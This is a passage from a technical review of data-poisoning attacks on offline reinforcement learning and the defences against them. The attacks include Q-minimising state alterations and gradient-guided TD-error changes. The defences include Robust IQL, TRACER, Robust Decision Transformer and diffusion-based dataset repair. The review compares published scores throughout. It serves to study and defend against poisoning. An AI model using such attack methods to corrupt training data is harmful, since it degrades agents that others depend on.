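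For a simple learner, however, a shared shift is worse than random noise. Suppose behaviour cloning is used with a one-dimensional state, the correct action equals the state, and the states have a standard deviation of 1. If 30% of the states receive uniform random noise between −1 and 1, a fitted straight line has a slope of 0.91 instead of 1, and its action at the average clean state is still correct. If the attacker instead adds 1 to each of those states, the slope is 0.83 and the action at the average clean state is wrong by 0.25. A shared direction can help only a learner flexible enough to fit the shifted copy separately, which a straight line can't do but a neural network with eleven inputs may be able to.

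### Does the attack fail to carry over to another critic?

The attacker chooses states with low values under Q_p, but another algorithm's critic may assign them different values. Such a mismatch would weaken the attack, but three results suggest that it isn't the main cause.

EDAC should be the easiest target for Yang and colleagues' attack, which uses an EDAC critic, but EDAC averages 12.4 under the attack and 1.0 under noise. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker and the victim both use IQL, and IQL also does better under the attack than under noise. Xu and colleagues report that on the Adroit task of moving a ball, BC scores 27.0 ± 2.6 under the attack and 7.2 ± 4.5 under noise. BC has no critic, so a mismatch between critics can't explain this difference of about 20 points.

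Poor transfer could still explain differences between experiments, such as IQL's varying results on Hopper. On present evidence, the location of the false states is the most plausible explanation for the results on the walking robots, and an incomplete search may have contributed on Kitchen. Both explanations are inferences from final scores, because none of these groups reports how far the search moved the states or how much it lowered Q_p.

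### Smaller changes on Walker2d

Qiu and colleagues' December 2025 experiments are the main evidence on the other side. In one comparison, they altered randomly chosen Walker2d records either with uniform noise or along a gradient that increases the size of the TD error. They tested CQL, IQL, BCQ and BEAR, the last two of which keep the policy close to the recorded actions. For each learner, they tried seven combinations of the share of altered records and the size of the change.

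The gradient-guided changes did more damage than random noise in all 28 cases. Averaged over the seven combinations, noise reduced CQL's return by 8% from its clean level, and the guided changes reduced it by 21%. For IQL, the reductions were 1% and 10%. Qiu and colleagues averaged over five seeds but don't report the spread, so the smaller differences, such as 2,714 against 2,745 for BEAR, may be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the same result appearing across learners and settings.

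Their objective overlaps with the Q-minimising one. When the attacker changes only s, the two objectives agree for records with a positive TD error and conflict for records with a negative one. The change in objective may therefore matter less than two other differences.

Qiu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the record, and their formula doesn't restrict the change to the state. Some of the attack's advantage over random noise could therefore come from altered actions or next states, where Yang and colleagues also found that guidance works.

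The other is the amount of corruption. The share of records altered multiplied by the size of the change is about 0.005 in all seven combinations. In the main tests by Yang and colleagues it is 0.3, which is sixty times as large if the units are comparable. If large changes lose their effect because they move the state away from the real data, a gradient-based attack should do more harm than random noise when the changes are small and lose that advantage when they are large. The two sets of results fit this pattern, but they differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

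### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A direct test would alter the same records in several ways, keep everything else fixed and train the same learners on each version:

| Change to the state | Uses Q_p? | Distance and direction |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | No | Moderate, scattered |
| Each dimension to a randomly chosen limit | No | Maximum, scattered |
| Every state towards the same corner of the box | No | Maximum, shared |
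| Lowest Q_p from a long search with several starts | Yes | Wherever the search ends |
| Highest Q_p from the same kind of search | Yes | Wherever the search ends |

If the randomly chosen limits do as little harm as the original attack, distance is enough to explain the result. If a single shared corner does less harm than scattered ones, direction matters too. The search for the highest Q_p tests whether the attacker is aiming at the wrong states. It puts the false records where the critic predicts high returns. If location determines the harm, this search should do more harm than the search for the lowest Q_p, even though it makes the recorded actions look worse than they are.

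The long search would show how much the original search missed, particularly if the experimenters also recorded the average fall in Q_p and the share of dimensions that reached their limits. Repeating the attack with EDAC, MSG and IQL critics against each learner would measure how well it transfers. The test should include small values of ε and low corruption rates, so that the fragile learners' scores still have room to fall. It should also include BC, to show how the attack affects imitation without a critic.

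With ten seeds on each of the three robots, the five versions require 150 training runs per learner for each combination of ε and corruption rate. At the speed Yang and colleagues measured for IQL, 150 runs would take one machine about 45 days, though the runs are independent and could run in parallel.

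## Can value-based training withstand it?

IQL and EDAC both learn a critic from the poisoned data, but IQL averages 34.4 under the Q-minimising state attack and EDAC only 12.4. Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's resilience mainly to how it turns its critic into a policy. In 2024 they built a more robust version of IQL based on the same step, and most later defences use that version as a baseline.

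### Why IQL holds up better than EDAC

EDAC trains its policy to output whatever action its critics rate highest. IQL's policy only imitates recorded actions, with weights that depend on the critic. In these experiments the policy gives one fixed action per state, so training it amounts to minimising a weighted squared error:

E[ exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))) · ‖a − π(s)‖² ]

IQL trains its policy to output roughly a weighted average of the actions recorded near each state, with weights that depend on the critic. Suppose the recorded torques near some posture lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and the critic wrongly gives a torque of 1 a high value. A policy trained to maximise the critic's value would output 1, but IQL's policy would stay in the recorded range because the critic's errors can change only the weights.

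Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of IQL. On Hopper and Walker2d, they added random noise to states, actions, rewards and next states, each at a rate of 0.1, so about 34% of records had at least one corrupted part. Setting τ to 0.5, which turns the lopsided average into an ordinary one, lowered the score, as did removing V and training the critic on its own estimate for the next state. But when they kept the lopsided average and replaced the imitation step with direct maximisation of Q, the score fell almost to zero, far below behaviour cloning.

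The result shows that IQL depends on its imitation step, but it is weaker evidence about EDAC. IQL's critic, unlike EDAC's, has no penalty for actions missing from the dataset, so a policy trained to maximise that critic's values could fail on clean data too. The published ablation did not test this, because it covers only corrupted data. A closer comparison would keep EDAC's critic and train the policy by weighted imitation.

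SQL uses weighted imitation but collapses under the Q-minimising state attack, and CQL maximises its critic but scores high on Hopper. These results also complicate the explanation.

### Robust IQL: normalised states

Robust IQL keeps IQL's imitation step and makes three changes. The simplest is to rescale every dimension of the state:

s → (s − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that dimension over all states and next states in the poisoned file. An attacker who alters 30% of the states changes only 15% of these values, because the next states are unchanged. With ε = 1, this can move μ by at most about 0.15 standard deviations, so the rescaling stays fairly accurate.

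Earlier work found that normalisation makes little difference to offline learning on clean data. Yang and colleagues found that it improved IQL in most of their corrupted settings, and suggest that it stops dimensions with large values from dominating. Normalisation may matter more against this attack because the attack's limits are proportional to each dimension's standard deviation. In raw units, the attack can change a joint velocity much more than the torso's height. After normalisation, the limits are about the same width in every dimension.

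### Robust IQL: the Huber loss

For the critic, Robust IQL replaces the squared TD error with the Huber loss. For a TD error x and a threshold δ, the loss is:

- x² / (2δ) if |x| ≤ δ
- |x| − δ/2 if |x| > δ

The gradient of the Huber loss grows with the TD error up to a threshold δ and then stays constant. With δ = 1, records with TD errors of 2 and 40 therefore produce equally large gradients, whereas under squared error the second gradient would be twenty times as large as the first.

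In the earlier example of ten records with similar states and actions, seven have correct targets of 60 and three altered ones have targets of 100. The critic predicts 72 when trained with squared error, but about 60.4 with the Huber loss (δ = 1), which almost eliminates the overvaluation. However, if an altered record has no clean neighbours, the critic fits its target of 100 under either loss.

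Yang and colleagues chose this loss because of the heavy-tailed targets that false next states produce. They prove that, for a table of states and actions and a fixed V, Huber regression recovers the right values as the number of records N grows. The error shrinks in proportion to

N^(−min{ν/(1+ν), 1/2})

where ν describes how extreme the noise in the targets may be. If the noise has a finite variance (ν = 1), halving the error takes four times as much data. With heavier tails, such as ν = 0.5, it takes eight times as much.

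The proof assumes that the noise averages to zero. This is reasonable for random errors but not for a critic-guided attack, whose errors are mostly in the same direction, so more data does not remove them.

The published values of δ are hard to interpret. In the formula, a small δ makes the loss resemble absolute error, but Yang and colleagues say it makes the loss resemble squared error. Their code may define δ differently, so readers should check that definition before using the tuned values in the formula.

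### Robust IQL: a low quantile of several critics

IQL trains two critics and uses the lower of their values. Robust IQL trains K critics, usually five, and uses Q_α, a low quantile of their estimates. With five critics, α = 0.25 gives the second-lowest estimate, and α = 0.1 gives a value 40% of the way from the lowest to the second-lowest. Q_α replaces Q in the losses for V and the policy.

Suppose five critics value a clean record at 58, 60, 61, 62 and 64, and an altered one at 60, 75, 85, 95 and 110. With α = 0.25, the clean record's value is 1 point below its average of 61, and the altered record's is 10 points below its average of 85. The method relies on critics' estimates varying more for attacked records, as they did in measurements by Yang and colleagues. Ensemble methods such as EDAC use this variation mainly to avoid unrecorded actions, whereas Robust IQL uses it to treat some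 of the records themselves as less reliable.

The choice of α can determine whether the policy copies a false record. If V is 70 based on the surrounding data, the altered record has an advantage of +15 with the average, +5 with α = 0.25 and −4 with α = 0.1. With β = 3, the policy still copies the action strongly in the first two cases but does not copy it in the third. If the altered record is isolated, V falls along with Q_α, so the low quantile offers no protection.

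A low quantile isn't necessarily more pessimistic than ordinary IQL, which uses the lower of two critics' estimates. With five critics, α = 0.25 gives the second-lowest estimate. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the second-lowest of five lies on average 0.50 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 0.56 for the lower of two. The main difference at this setting is stability, since the second-lowest of five varies about a third less from one set of critics to another. Lowering α to 0.1 raises the average penalty to about 0.9 standard deviations.

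### How well Robust IQL does

Under the Q-minimising state attack, Robust IQL scores 35.7 on HalfCheetah, 70.0 on Walker2d and 50.8 on Hopper, while IQL scores 32.6, 37.7 and 32.8. If Robust IQL's best score on each robot across the eight corruption tests is used as its clean score, the attack lowers its score by about 29%, compared with 52% for IQL.

Walker2d accounts for most of the improvement. The difference on HalfCheetah is within the noise, and CQL, which has no defence against corruption, scores 78.0 on Hopper. Robust IQL is more consistent than CQL, which scores only 5.0 on HalfCheetah. Yang and colleagues also report that Robust IQL's scores vary less during training, so the choice of when to stop matters less.

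They then removed each of the three changes in turn and averaged the results for Walker2d and Hopper. Normalisation helped no matter which part of the record was corrupted. The quantile helped more when states or actions were corrupted, and the Huber loss helped more when rewards or next states were. When all four parts were corrupted at once, at a rate of 0.2 each, the Huber loss helped most.

The Huber loss may help little with false states because they can move a record to a region with no clean data. A false next state leaves s and a unchanged, so the record usually has clean neighbours that can outweigh it. Yang and colleagues don't measure how isolated the records are, so this explanation remains a guess.

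### Settings chosen for a known attack

Yang and colleagues tuned Robust IQL separately for each robot, attack and type of corruption (random or deliberate). They searched over 24 combinations of two ensemble sizes, three quantiles and four Huber settings. IQL used the same τ and β throughout.

A real defender couldn't do this, because they wouldn't know which part of the records an attacker had changed, or whether anyone had changed them. Finding the best settings also requires running the trained policies, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

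Part of the problem is that picking the best of 24 combinations can inflate the reported score by chance. If all 24 were equally good, and the reported scores came from the same runs used to choose among them, the highest average would exceed the true mean by about two standard errors. Given the published spreads over four seeds, that is about 5 points on Walker2d and 7 on Hopper. This effect is too small to explain Robust IQL's 32-point lead over IQL on Walker2d, but it could explain a substantial part of the 18-point lead on Hopper.

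The settings that suit each attack may also conflict. A low quantile penalises altered states, but it can make the values too pessimistic when the next states are false. On Hopper, Yang and colleagues therefore used α = 0.25 against the state attack and α = 0.5 against the next-state attack. They don't report how either setting performs against the other attack.

A fairer test would fix one configuration before seeing the attack. In the Robust IQL experiments with all four parts of the data corrupted, five critics, α = 0.1 and a Huber setting of 1.0 gave the best or nearly the best results. That configuration would be a sensible default, but for all three robots it differs from the settings used for the published state-attack scores. Those scores are better read as what Robust IQL can achieve when tuned for the attack.

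### Weighting records by uncertainty: UWMSG

Instead of changing the shape of the loss, a learner can give doubtful records less weight. Ye and colleagues did this in 2023 with UWMSG, a version of the ensemble method MSG. Each of its ten critics minimises

E[ (target − Q(s,a))² / σ² ], with σ² = max(1, standard deviation of the ten estimates)

If the critics' estimates for a record have a standard deviation of 20, the record counts one twentieth as much as one on which they nearly agree.

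The weights come from a theoretical analysis. In ordinary least squares, the error bound grows with the square root of the total corruption ζ. With the weights, the corruption contributes αζ, where α is a ratio that the learner can make small (this α is unrelated to Robust IQL's quantile). The right α depends on ζ, which a defender wouldn't know, so Ye and colleagues tune α in their experiments.

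The analysis and tests behind UWMSG covered only false rewards and next states. Over twelve such tests, with ten seeds each, UWMSG's average return was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for MSG.

Two groups later ran UWMSG under the Q-minimising state attack, and it did hardly better than MSG. It was plausible that the idea behind it would extend to altered states, because a record with a false state looks the same to the learner as one with a true state and a false outcome, and the critics' estimates might diverge in the same way. The table compares the two groups' results with those of other learners.

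| Learner | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSG | 1.1 | 2.9 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| UWMSG, run by Yang and colleagues | 1.3 | 9.9 | 13.6 | 8.3 |
| UWMSG, run by Yang, Wang and colleagues | 1.9 | 6.3 | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| CQL | 5.0 | 61.8 | 78.0 | 48.3 |
| Robust IQL | 35.7 | 70.0 | 50.8 | 52.2 |
| TRACER | 36.8 | 70.0 | 64.5 | 57.1 |

Yang and colleagues speculate that UWMSG's uncertainty estimates are unstable. Another likely reason is that its policy still maximises the critic's value estimates, so a few overvalued actions can distort it. Weighting also shares a weakness with the Huber loss. It helps when clean records conflict with a false one, but a critic can still fit an isolated false record that has little weight. Once all ten critics have fitted it, their estimates agree, and the record regains its full weight.

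Disagreement between critics is an imperfect sign of corruption, because their estimates also differ on genuine records that have few neighbours. These may include the rare good episodes in a log of mostly mediocre behaviour, so a method that gives uncertain records less weight could lose some of the most useful data.

### Weighting records by entropy: TRACER

TRACER, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, combines uncertainty weights with Robust IQL's imitation step, Huber loss and low quantile. Its critics represent each record's distribution of possible returns with 32 sampled values.

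Three more networks each learn to reconstruct one part of the record, either the state, the action or the reward, from the estimated return and other parts of the record. The training loss penalises the critic if its estimate changes when a reconstructed part replaces the recorded one. This makes the value estimate depend on all three parts, so an inconsistency in any of them can show up as uncertainty about the return.

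TRACER measures this uncertainty by the entropy H of the return distribution and weights the record by 1/exp(H). For a uniform distribution of width w, the entropy is ln w, so the weight is 1/w. A record whose return is spread evenly over a range of 40 gets a quarter of the weight of one with a range of 10. In practice, TRACER also rescales the entropies within each batch. As Yang, Wang and colleagues describe it, the weight applies to the reconstruction losses but not the TD loss, so a doubtful record still influences the critic through its target.

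To check that entropy identifies false records, they repeatedly compared the average entropy of 32 altered records with that of 32 clean ones. As training went on, the altered group had the higher average more often, though with large swings. Telling groups apart is much easier than identifying a single false record. If altered records had an entropy only 0.3 standard deviations higher on average, the group comparison would be right about 88% of the time, but a comparison of two individual records would be right only about 58% of the time. The check also used data in which all four parts were corrupted, so it doesn't show how well entropy detects records in which only the states were altered.

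Under the Q-minimising state attack, TRACER matches Robust IQL on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and beats it by 13.7 points on Hopper. Yang, Wang and colleagues state that they took the Huber setting, the ensemble size and the quantile from Robust IQL. Their published settings for this attack match Robust IQL's on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but on Hopper, the only robot with a clear gain, they list a Huber setting of 0.5 instead of Robust IQL's 1.0.

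Their own experiments show how much this setting can matter. When the attacker reversed rewards on Hopper, TRACER scored 82.2 with a Huber setting of 0.01 and 51.3 with a setting of 1.0. Robust IQL scored 65.8 under the same attack, so the setting determines which method looks better. These runs used only two seeds and a smaller batch size, but the 31-point gap is larger than most differences between published defences.

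TRACER is also slower to train. Yang, Wang and colleagues estimate 19.4 seconds per 1,000 updates on Hopper, compared with 9.2 for Robust IQL, and their full runs on the three robots took 40.6 hours on average.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

In 2025, Xu and Chen left the losses of IQL and Robust IQL unchanged and replaced the optimiser for the V network. Sharpness-aware minimisation steers training away from the sharp minima that they blame for the damage. Each update of the parameters θ has two steps:

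1. Compute the gradient of the loss L and move a fixed distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest: θ' = θ + ρ · ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖.
2. Compute the gradient again at θ' and use it to update the original θ.

With one parameter θ and a loss of 50θ², moving 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5. With a loss of 0.5θ², the same move raises it by only 0.005. Both losses are zero at their minimum, but the optimiser favours the second because it takes into account the loss at nearby values of θ. This requires a second gradient calculation for the V network at every update.

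Xu and Chen tested the method on data in which 30% of the states had been altered to minimise their Q-values. The table shows the scores with the standard optimiser (Adam) and with the sharpness-aware one, averaged over three seeds.

| Learner | Optimiser for V | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Standard | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 21.2 ± 12.6 | 41.9 ± 1.3 | 31.1 |
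| IQL | Sharpness-aware | 32.4 ± 2.3 | 31.9 ± 4.0 | 67.2 ± 10.4 | 43.8 |
| Robust IQL | Standard | 38.5 ± 0.7 | 41.9 ± 8.4 | 49.1 ± 3.0 | 43.2 |
| Robust IQL | Sharpness-aware | 35.9 ± 3.1 | 50.1 ± 10.8 | 65.3 ± 15.1 | 50.4 |

Five of the six scores rise. On average, ordinary IQL with the new optimiser does as well as Robust IQL without it, which is a good result for such a small change. But with three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 times the spread in each direction, so the intervals overlap even for the 25-point gain on Hopper.

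When states, actions and rewards were deliberately changed together, the new optimiser lowered Robust IQL's score on two of the three robots, including a fall from 60.4 to 49.8 on Hopper. These results don't support Xu and Chen's description of the improvement as consistent. The tuning objection also applies here, because they chose ρ separately for each robot and learner, and used different values for random and deliberate corruption in three of the six cases.

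Their baseline scores also raise doubts about how well the earlier results replicate. Robust IQL scores 41.9 on Walker2d in their experiments, compared with 70.0 in the original ones. They took its settings from the published code, and these may suit the attack less well, which could partly explain the gap. But IQL, which Yang and colleagues didn't tune for each attack, also scores lower on Walker2d, at 21.2 compared with 37.7 originally. Differences in the attacker's critic or in the random choice of records may have made the poisoned Walker2d data more harmful. With so few seeds, chance may also have contributed.

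### Robust Policy Expansion

In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, the learner continues training in the simulator after its offline phase. New experience could correct errors from the poisoned log, but about half of the new records are also corrupted before the learner uses them.

The method first trains a policy offline for two million updates with IQL or Robust IQL, then freezes it and trains a second policy during one million online steps. At each step, both policies propose an action, and the method chooses between them at random. The derivation makes the probability of choosing action a_i from policy π_i proportional to

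exp( Q(s,a_i)/α + κ · (Q(s,a_i) − V(s)) / π_i(a_i|s) )

where α is a temperature and κ controls the strength of the second term. If an action looks worse than average and its own policy rarely proposes it, the second term is strongly negative. This targets a problem that the paper finds in policies trained on corrupted data, which give small probabilities to many bad actions and so waste time exploring them.

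Suppose V is 9.9, and the two proposals have values of 10.0 and 9.8 and probability densities of 0.5 and 0.005. With 1/α = 3 and κ = 0.1, the first term alone would select the better action 65% of the time, and both terms together would select it 93% of the time. In the main text, the second term appears outside the exponential, which can produce negative probabilities, so the version in the derivation makes more sense.

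When the states are corrupted, the method also trains the policy differently, weighting each recorded action by exp(−3(Q − V)²) instead of IQL's exp(β(Q − V)). An action whose Q is 20 points above V then gets almost no weight, whereas IQL would weight it very heavily. This could protect the policy from overvalued false records, though it would also discard an action that really was that good. *Robust Policy Expansion* reports that this weighting helps only with corrupted states, so a defender would again need to know the kind of attack.

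The published results for corrupted states cover only random noise. The table shows Robust IQL's score, averaged over five seeds, before the online phase and after each of three ways of continuing training. Plain policy expansion also combines a frozen policy with a new one, but it chooses between them using only the first term of the formula.

| Stage | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Average |
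|---|---|---|---|---|
| After offline training | 19.7 | 32.2 | 78.3 | 43.4 |
| Robust IQL, continued online | 21.3 | 17.0 | 29.2 | 22.5 |
| Plain policy expansion | 20.9 | 25.6 | 45.9 | 30.8 |
| Robust Policy Expansion | 22.5 | 30.5 | 73.1 | 42.0 |

With noisy states, a million further training steps bring no overall improvement, but the method avoids most of the damage that continued training would otherwise do. The results are much better for other kinds of corruption. With noisy actions on HalfCheetah, for example, the score rises from 43.5 to 77.8.

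*Robust Policy Expansion* doesn't test Q-minimised states in either the offline or the online phase. Its only critic-guided attack alters next states during the online phase, after offline training on randomly corrupted next states. Its results on corrupted states therefore can't show whether online training would repair a policy that had learned from Q-minimised states, particularly if the online data were clean.

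## Do sequence models and data repair do better?

Decision Transformer copes well with altered states, although it wasn't designed to resist poisoning. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the full datasets, it averages 50.2 under the Q-minimising state attack, close to Robust IQL's 52.2. If we again use each method's best scores across the same corruption tests in place of its clean scores, Decision Transformer loses about 18% of its score and Robust IQL about 29%.

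This resistance doesn't extend to false actions. When the attacker alters actions instead of states, Decision Transformer averages 13.4 and Robust IQL 53.8. Decision Transformer learns by predicting the recorded actions, so a false action corrupts its training target, while a false state corrupts only part of its input.

### Why altered states do less damage

Decision Transformer minimises the squared error between the action it predicts and the recorded one:

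E[ ‖π(previous steps, R_t, s_t) − a_t‖² ]

Here R_t is the return-to-go, and the sequence contains the current step and up to 19 previous ones. The state attack leaves a_t and R_t accurate. The target doesn't include a value estimate, so an error at one false state can't spread to earlier steps in the episode as it does in a critic.

The history may also help the network distinguish false states from real ones. Behaviour cloning receives a single state, so it cannot distinguish a false record from a real visit to that posture. In a sequence, the false state follows a jump that the robot could not have made in 0.008 seconds. A large enough network could learn to rely on the earlier states after such a jump, and to respond normally when the robot reaches the same posture smoothly, as it always does in the clean simulator. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

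Xu and colleagues varied three features of the network. Adding transformer blocks, the layers that relate the steps of a sequence to each other, improved scores on both the MuJoCo and Kitchen tasks. They suggest that a long history helps more on Kitchen and the return-to-go helps more on MuJoCo, because Kitchen's sparse rewards make the return-to-go uninformative. The result for network size is the hardest to interpret, because a larger network may perform better with or without poisoning.

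They also replaced the policy networks in UWMSG and Robust IQL with transformers, leaving the value networks unchanged. This helped Robust IQL considerably, especially on Adroit, but didn't help UWMSG. A likely reason is that Robust IQL's policy imitates recorded actions, which are easier to predict from a history of earlier steps, while UWMSG's policy follows its critic, whose errors a better policy network can't correct.

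A long history also brings more false states into each prediction. On Kitchen, where the history matters most, Decision Transformer scores 37.9 under the state attack and 48.1 when the attacker reverses rewards instead. The gap between the two attacks is 3.3 points on MuJoCo and 5.6 on Adroit. Reversing rewards also does damage because it corrupts the return-to-go, so altered states may lower scores by more than these gaps.

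Working without a critic has a drawback even on clean data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that Decision Transformer may struggle to stitch together parts of different episodes. Suppose one Hopper episode recovers from a stumble and then falls, while another starts badly but hops well from the same recovered posture. A critic can connect the two because the posture's high value enters the targets for the steps that lead to it. The return-to-go in the first episode reflects only that episode, which ends in a fall. This may be why Decision Transformer scores at most 78.0 on Hopper in Yang and colleagues' corruption tests, while IQL scores 95 on clean data.

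### Robust Decision Transformer

Xu and colleagues built Robust Decision Transformer by adding embedding dropout, Gaussian weighting and iterative correction to Decision Transformer. The network also predicts each reward, which improved scores under random state and action noise. Iterative correction repairs actions and rewards but not states, so only the dropout and weighting can help against an attack that alters states to minimise Q-values.

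The network converts each state, action and return-to-go into a longer list of numbers, called an embedding. During training, embedding dropout sets a random 10% or 20% of these numbers to zero, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Under a state attack, this worked better than hiding whole states or individual state dimensions. Xu and colleagues explain that a corrupted sequence has less redundant information, so removing raw state values loses too much.

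Gaussian weighting reduces the influence of records that the network predicts badly. If δ is the distance between the predicted and the recorded action, the weight is

w = exp(−β · δ²)

With β = 1, the value used for MuJoCo, an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gives 0.02. A record's influence on the network is proportional to δ · w, the error times its weight. This product peaks at an error of 0.71 and falls to less than a tenth of that peak at an error of 2. Under the Huber loss in Robust IQL, the influence of a large error stays constant as the error grows.

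Xu and colleagues intended the weights for false actions and rewards, but the weights can also reduce the influence of records with false states. If the recorded torques don't suit the altered posture, the network predicts different ones, and the large error lowers the record's weight. This works only as long as the network hasn't fitted the false record.

There is little evidence that the weights help against this attack. Behaviour cloning with the same kind of weighting averages 30.6 under the state attack, compared with 31.2 without the weighting. Under the action attack, the weighting nearly doubles the score, from 6.3 to 12.2. On Adroit, the published setting for random state noise is β = 0.1, at which even an error of 1 reduces the weight by only 10%. Xu and colleagues used almost the same settings for the deliberate attacks, so the improvement on Adroit probably comes mainly from the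 dropout or the reward prediction.

Iterative correction starts halfway through training. It permanently replaces actions that have unusually large prediction errors with the network's predictions. Under the action attack, 80% to 90% of the actions it flagged at that point had been corrupted. Xu and colleagues turn on action correction only when actions are corrupted and reward correction only when rewards are, so to do the same, a real defender would have to know what the attacker had changed.

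Correcting states lowered the scores. Predicting a state is harder than predicting an action because it requires learning the physics of the task. In Kitchen, for example, a state has 60 dimensions and an action has 9. The false states in the training data make the predictions even worse.

### Scores under the state attack

The table shows average scores under the Q-minimising state attack in the small-data tests of 2025, where the data is stored as trajectories.

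| Task group | BC | Robust IQL | Decision Transformer | Robust Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (10%) | 9.9 | 11.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Kitchen | 23.4 | 40.4 | 37.9 | 49.1 |
| Adroit (1%) | 60.2 | 44.5 | 85.3 | 95.4 |
| Average | 31.2 | 32.0 | 48.4 | 56.0 |

Most of the advantage over Robust IQL comes from using a sequence model. Plain Decision Transformer is 16.4 points ahead, and the added defences contribute another 7.6. Kitchen is the exception, where Robust IQL beats plain Decision Transformer.

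Nearly two thirds of those 7.6 points come from two of the nine tasks. The score rises from 37.6 to 61.1 on the smallest Kitchen dataset and from 90.1 to 110.9 on the Adroit hammer task. With four seeds, only the Kitchen gain is large enough to separate the 95% confidence intervals. On Hopper, the two versions score 38.9 and 39.1.

When Liu and colleagues ran the same attack on the same nine tasks, the defences added only 3.8 points, from 49.9 to 53.7. On the smallest Kitchen dataset, the gain shrank from 23.5 points to 10.0, mainly because plain Decision Transformer scored 48.4 instead of 37.6. The defences probably help, but how much is uncertain.

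### Larger datasets and higher corruption rates

Robust IQL is more competitive when it has more data. With random corruption on the full MuJoCo datasets, it averages 47.0 over the three kinds of corruption, compared with 48.9 for Decision Transformer and 53.3 for Robust Decision Transformer. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern at intermediate sizes, although Robust Decision Transformer scored highest at every size they tested.

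These averages don't show how poorly Robust IQL handles random state noise. It scores only 22.7, compared with 42.1 for Decision Transformer, though it leads both transformers when actions or rewards are random. The shorter training in these tests may account for part of the low score.

For the Q-minimising state attack on the full datasets, the ranking of methods depends on the experiment. Robust IQL matched Decision Transformer in the tests by Yang and colleagues, which gave Robust IQL its data as tuples. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, which stored all data as trajectories, Robust IQL averaged 28.1 and Decision Transformer 35.4. Robust Decision Transformer averaged 44.0, only slightly above CQL at 43.6. A defender with plenty of data therefore has less reason to give up the critic than the small-data results suggest.

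High corruption rates remain a problem for sequence models, as Robust Decision Transformer's results with random state noise on Walker2d showed. When the rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the average number of false states in a full sequence rises from six to ten, and the chance that the current and previous states are both true falls from 49% to 25%. This leaves the network with fewer true states to use as context.

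### How ADG finds and restores altered states

A data owner can also try to repair the dataset before training. Ambient Diffusion-Guided Dataset Recovery (ADG), the method that Liu and colleagues propose, does this with diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns by adding noise to real examples and predicting the noise. At noise level k, an example x becomes

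x_k = √ᾱ_k · x + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · noise

where ᾱ_k falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the level rises. A trained model can remove noise step by step until a realistic example remains.

Ordinary training fails on a poisoned dataset because the model learns to reproduce the false states too. ADG avoids this by training its detector only at high noise levels, where true and false states are harder to tell apart. If an altered state is off by one standard deviation in some dimension, the difference is about ten times the standard deviation of the added noise at ᾱ = 0.99, but only a third of it at ᾱ = 0.1. Too much noise would also hide the robot's real movement, so Liu and colleagues compromised by setting the lowest training level at 30 out of 100.

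The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Train the detector on windows of 11 consecutive states. Add noise up to level 30 to every window, whether or not it contains false states, then add more and train the network to recover the level-30 version.
2. Score every state in the dataset. Place it at the centre of its window, have the detector estimate the noise at level 30, and take the squared size of the estimate for the central state. Rescale all the scores to between 0 and 1, and flag any state above 0.20.
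3. Train a second diffusion model, the denoiser, at all noise levels. Leave the flagged states out of its loss so that it doesn't learn to reproduce them.
4. Run the denoiser on the window around each flagged state, and replace that state with the central state of the result. Leave the other states unchanged.
5. Train any offline learner on the repaired dataset. Liu and colleagues used CQL, IQL, Robust IQL and both versions of Decision Transformer.

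The windows include states from before and after the suspect one, which makes restoring a state easier than predicting it from the past alone. This may explain why ADG succeeds where state correction in Robust Decision Transformer failed. Detection and restoration on Walker2d improved as the window grew from one state to seven, and changed little beyond that. Using one diffusion model for both tasks gave smaller gains than using two.

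### How reliable is the detector?

The theory behind the detector treats corruption as Gaussian noise. If ι is the size of that noise and σ the detector's own prediction error, the difference in score between altered and clean states, relative to the clean score, is

ι² · ᾱ / ((1 − ᾱ) · σ²)

Halving the change therefore cuts the signal to a quarter. The formula also explains why ADG scores the states at level 30, which is the lowest level it trained the detector on and so has the largest ᾱ.

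Unlike Gaussian noise, the Q-minimising attack may push many states in the same direction, and a detector trained on the poisoned data could learn that shared shift as normal. But the attack also tends to move states further than random noise does, which should make the altered states easier to find.

Liu and colleagues measured detection errors only for random state noise. Their detector missed fewer false states with a lowest training level of 30 than with 15 or 50. An ordinary diffusion model detected some false states at first but soon overfitted to them. On Walker2d, a threshold of 0.20 brought the repaired data closest to the original. A defender without the original data couldn't make this comparison, but Liu and colleagues used 0.20 on all their tasks.

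No detection rate is available for the Q-minimising attack, so the best evidence is how well learners do on the repaired data.

### What repair adds under the attack

The table shows average scores before and after repair, under the Q-minimising state attack.

| Learner | MuJoCo, full | MuJoCo (10%) | Kitchen | Adroit (1%) | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 43.6 → 45.4 | 3.9 → 7.0 | 1.3 → 4.0 | −0.1 → −0.1 | 12.2 → 14.0 |
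| IQL | 36.8 → 41.0 | 11.8 → 15.6 | 37.9 → 43.1 | 42.2 → 51.7 | 32.2 → 37.9 |
| Robust IQL | 28.1 → 40.3 | 11.2 → 13.8 | 40.4 → 44.8 | 44.5 → 58.7 | 31.1 → 39.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 35.4 → 51.2 | 22.8 → 38.4 | 36.4 → 50.7 | 90.4 → 101.5 | 46.2 → 60.4 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 44.0 → 56.0 | 22.6 → 35.3 | 41.6 → 49.4 | 96.8 → 89.9 | 51.3 → 57.6 |

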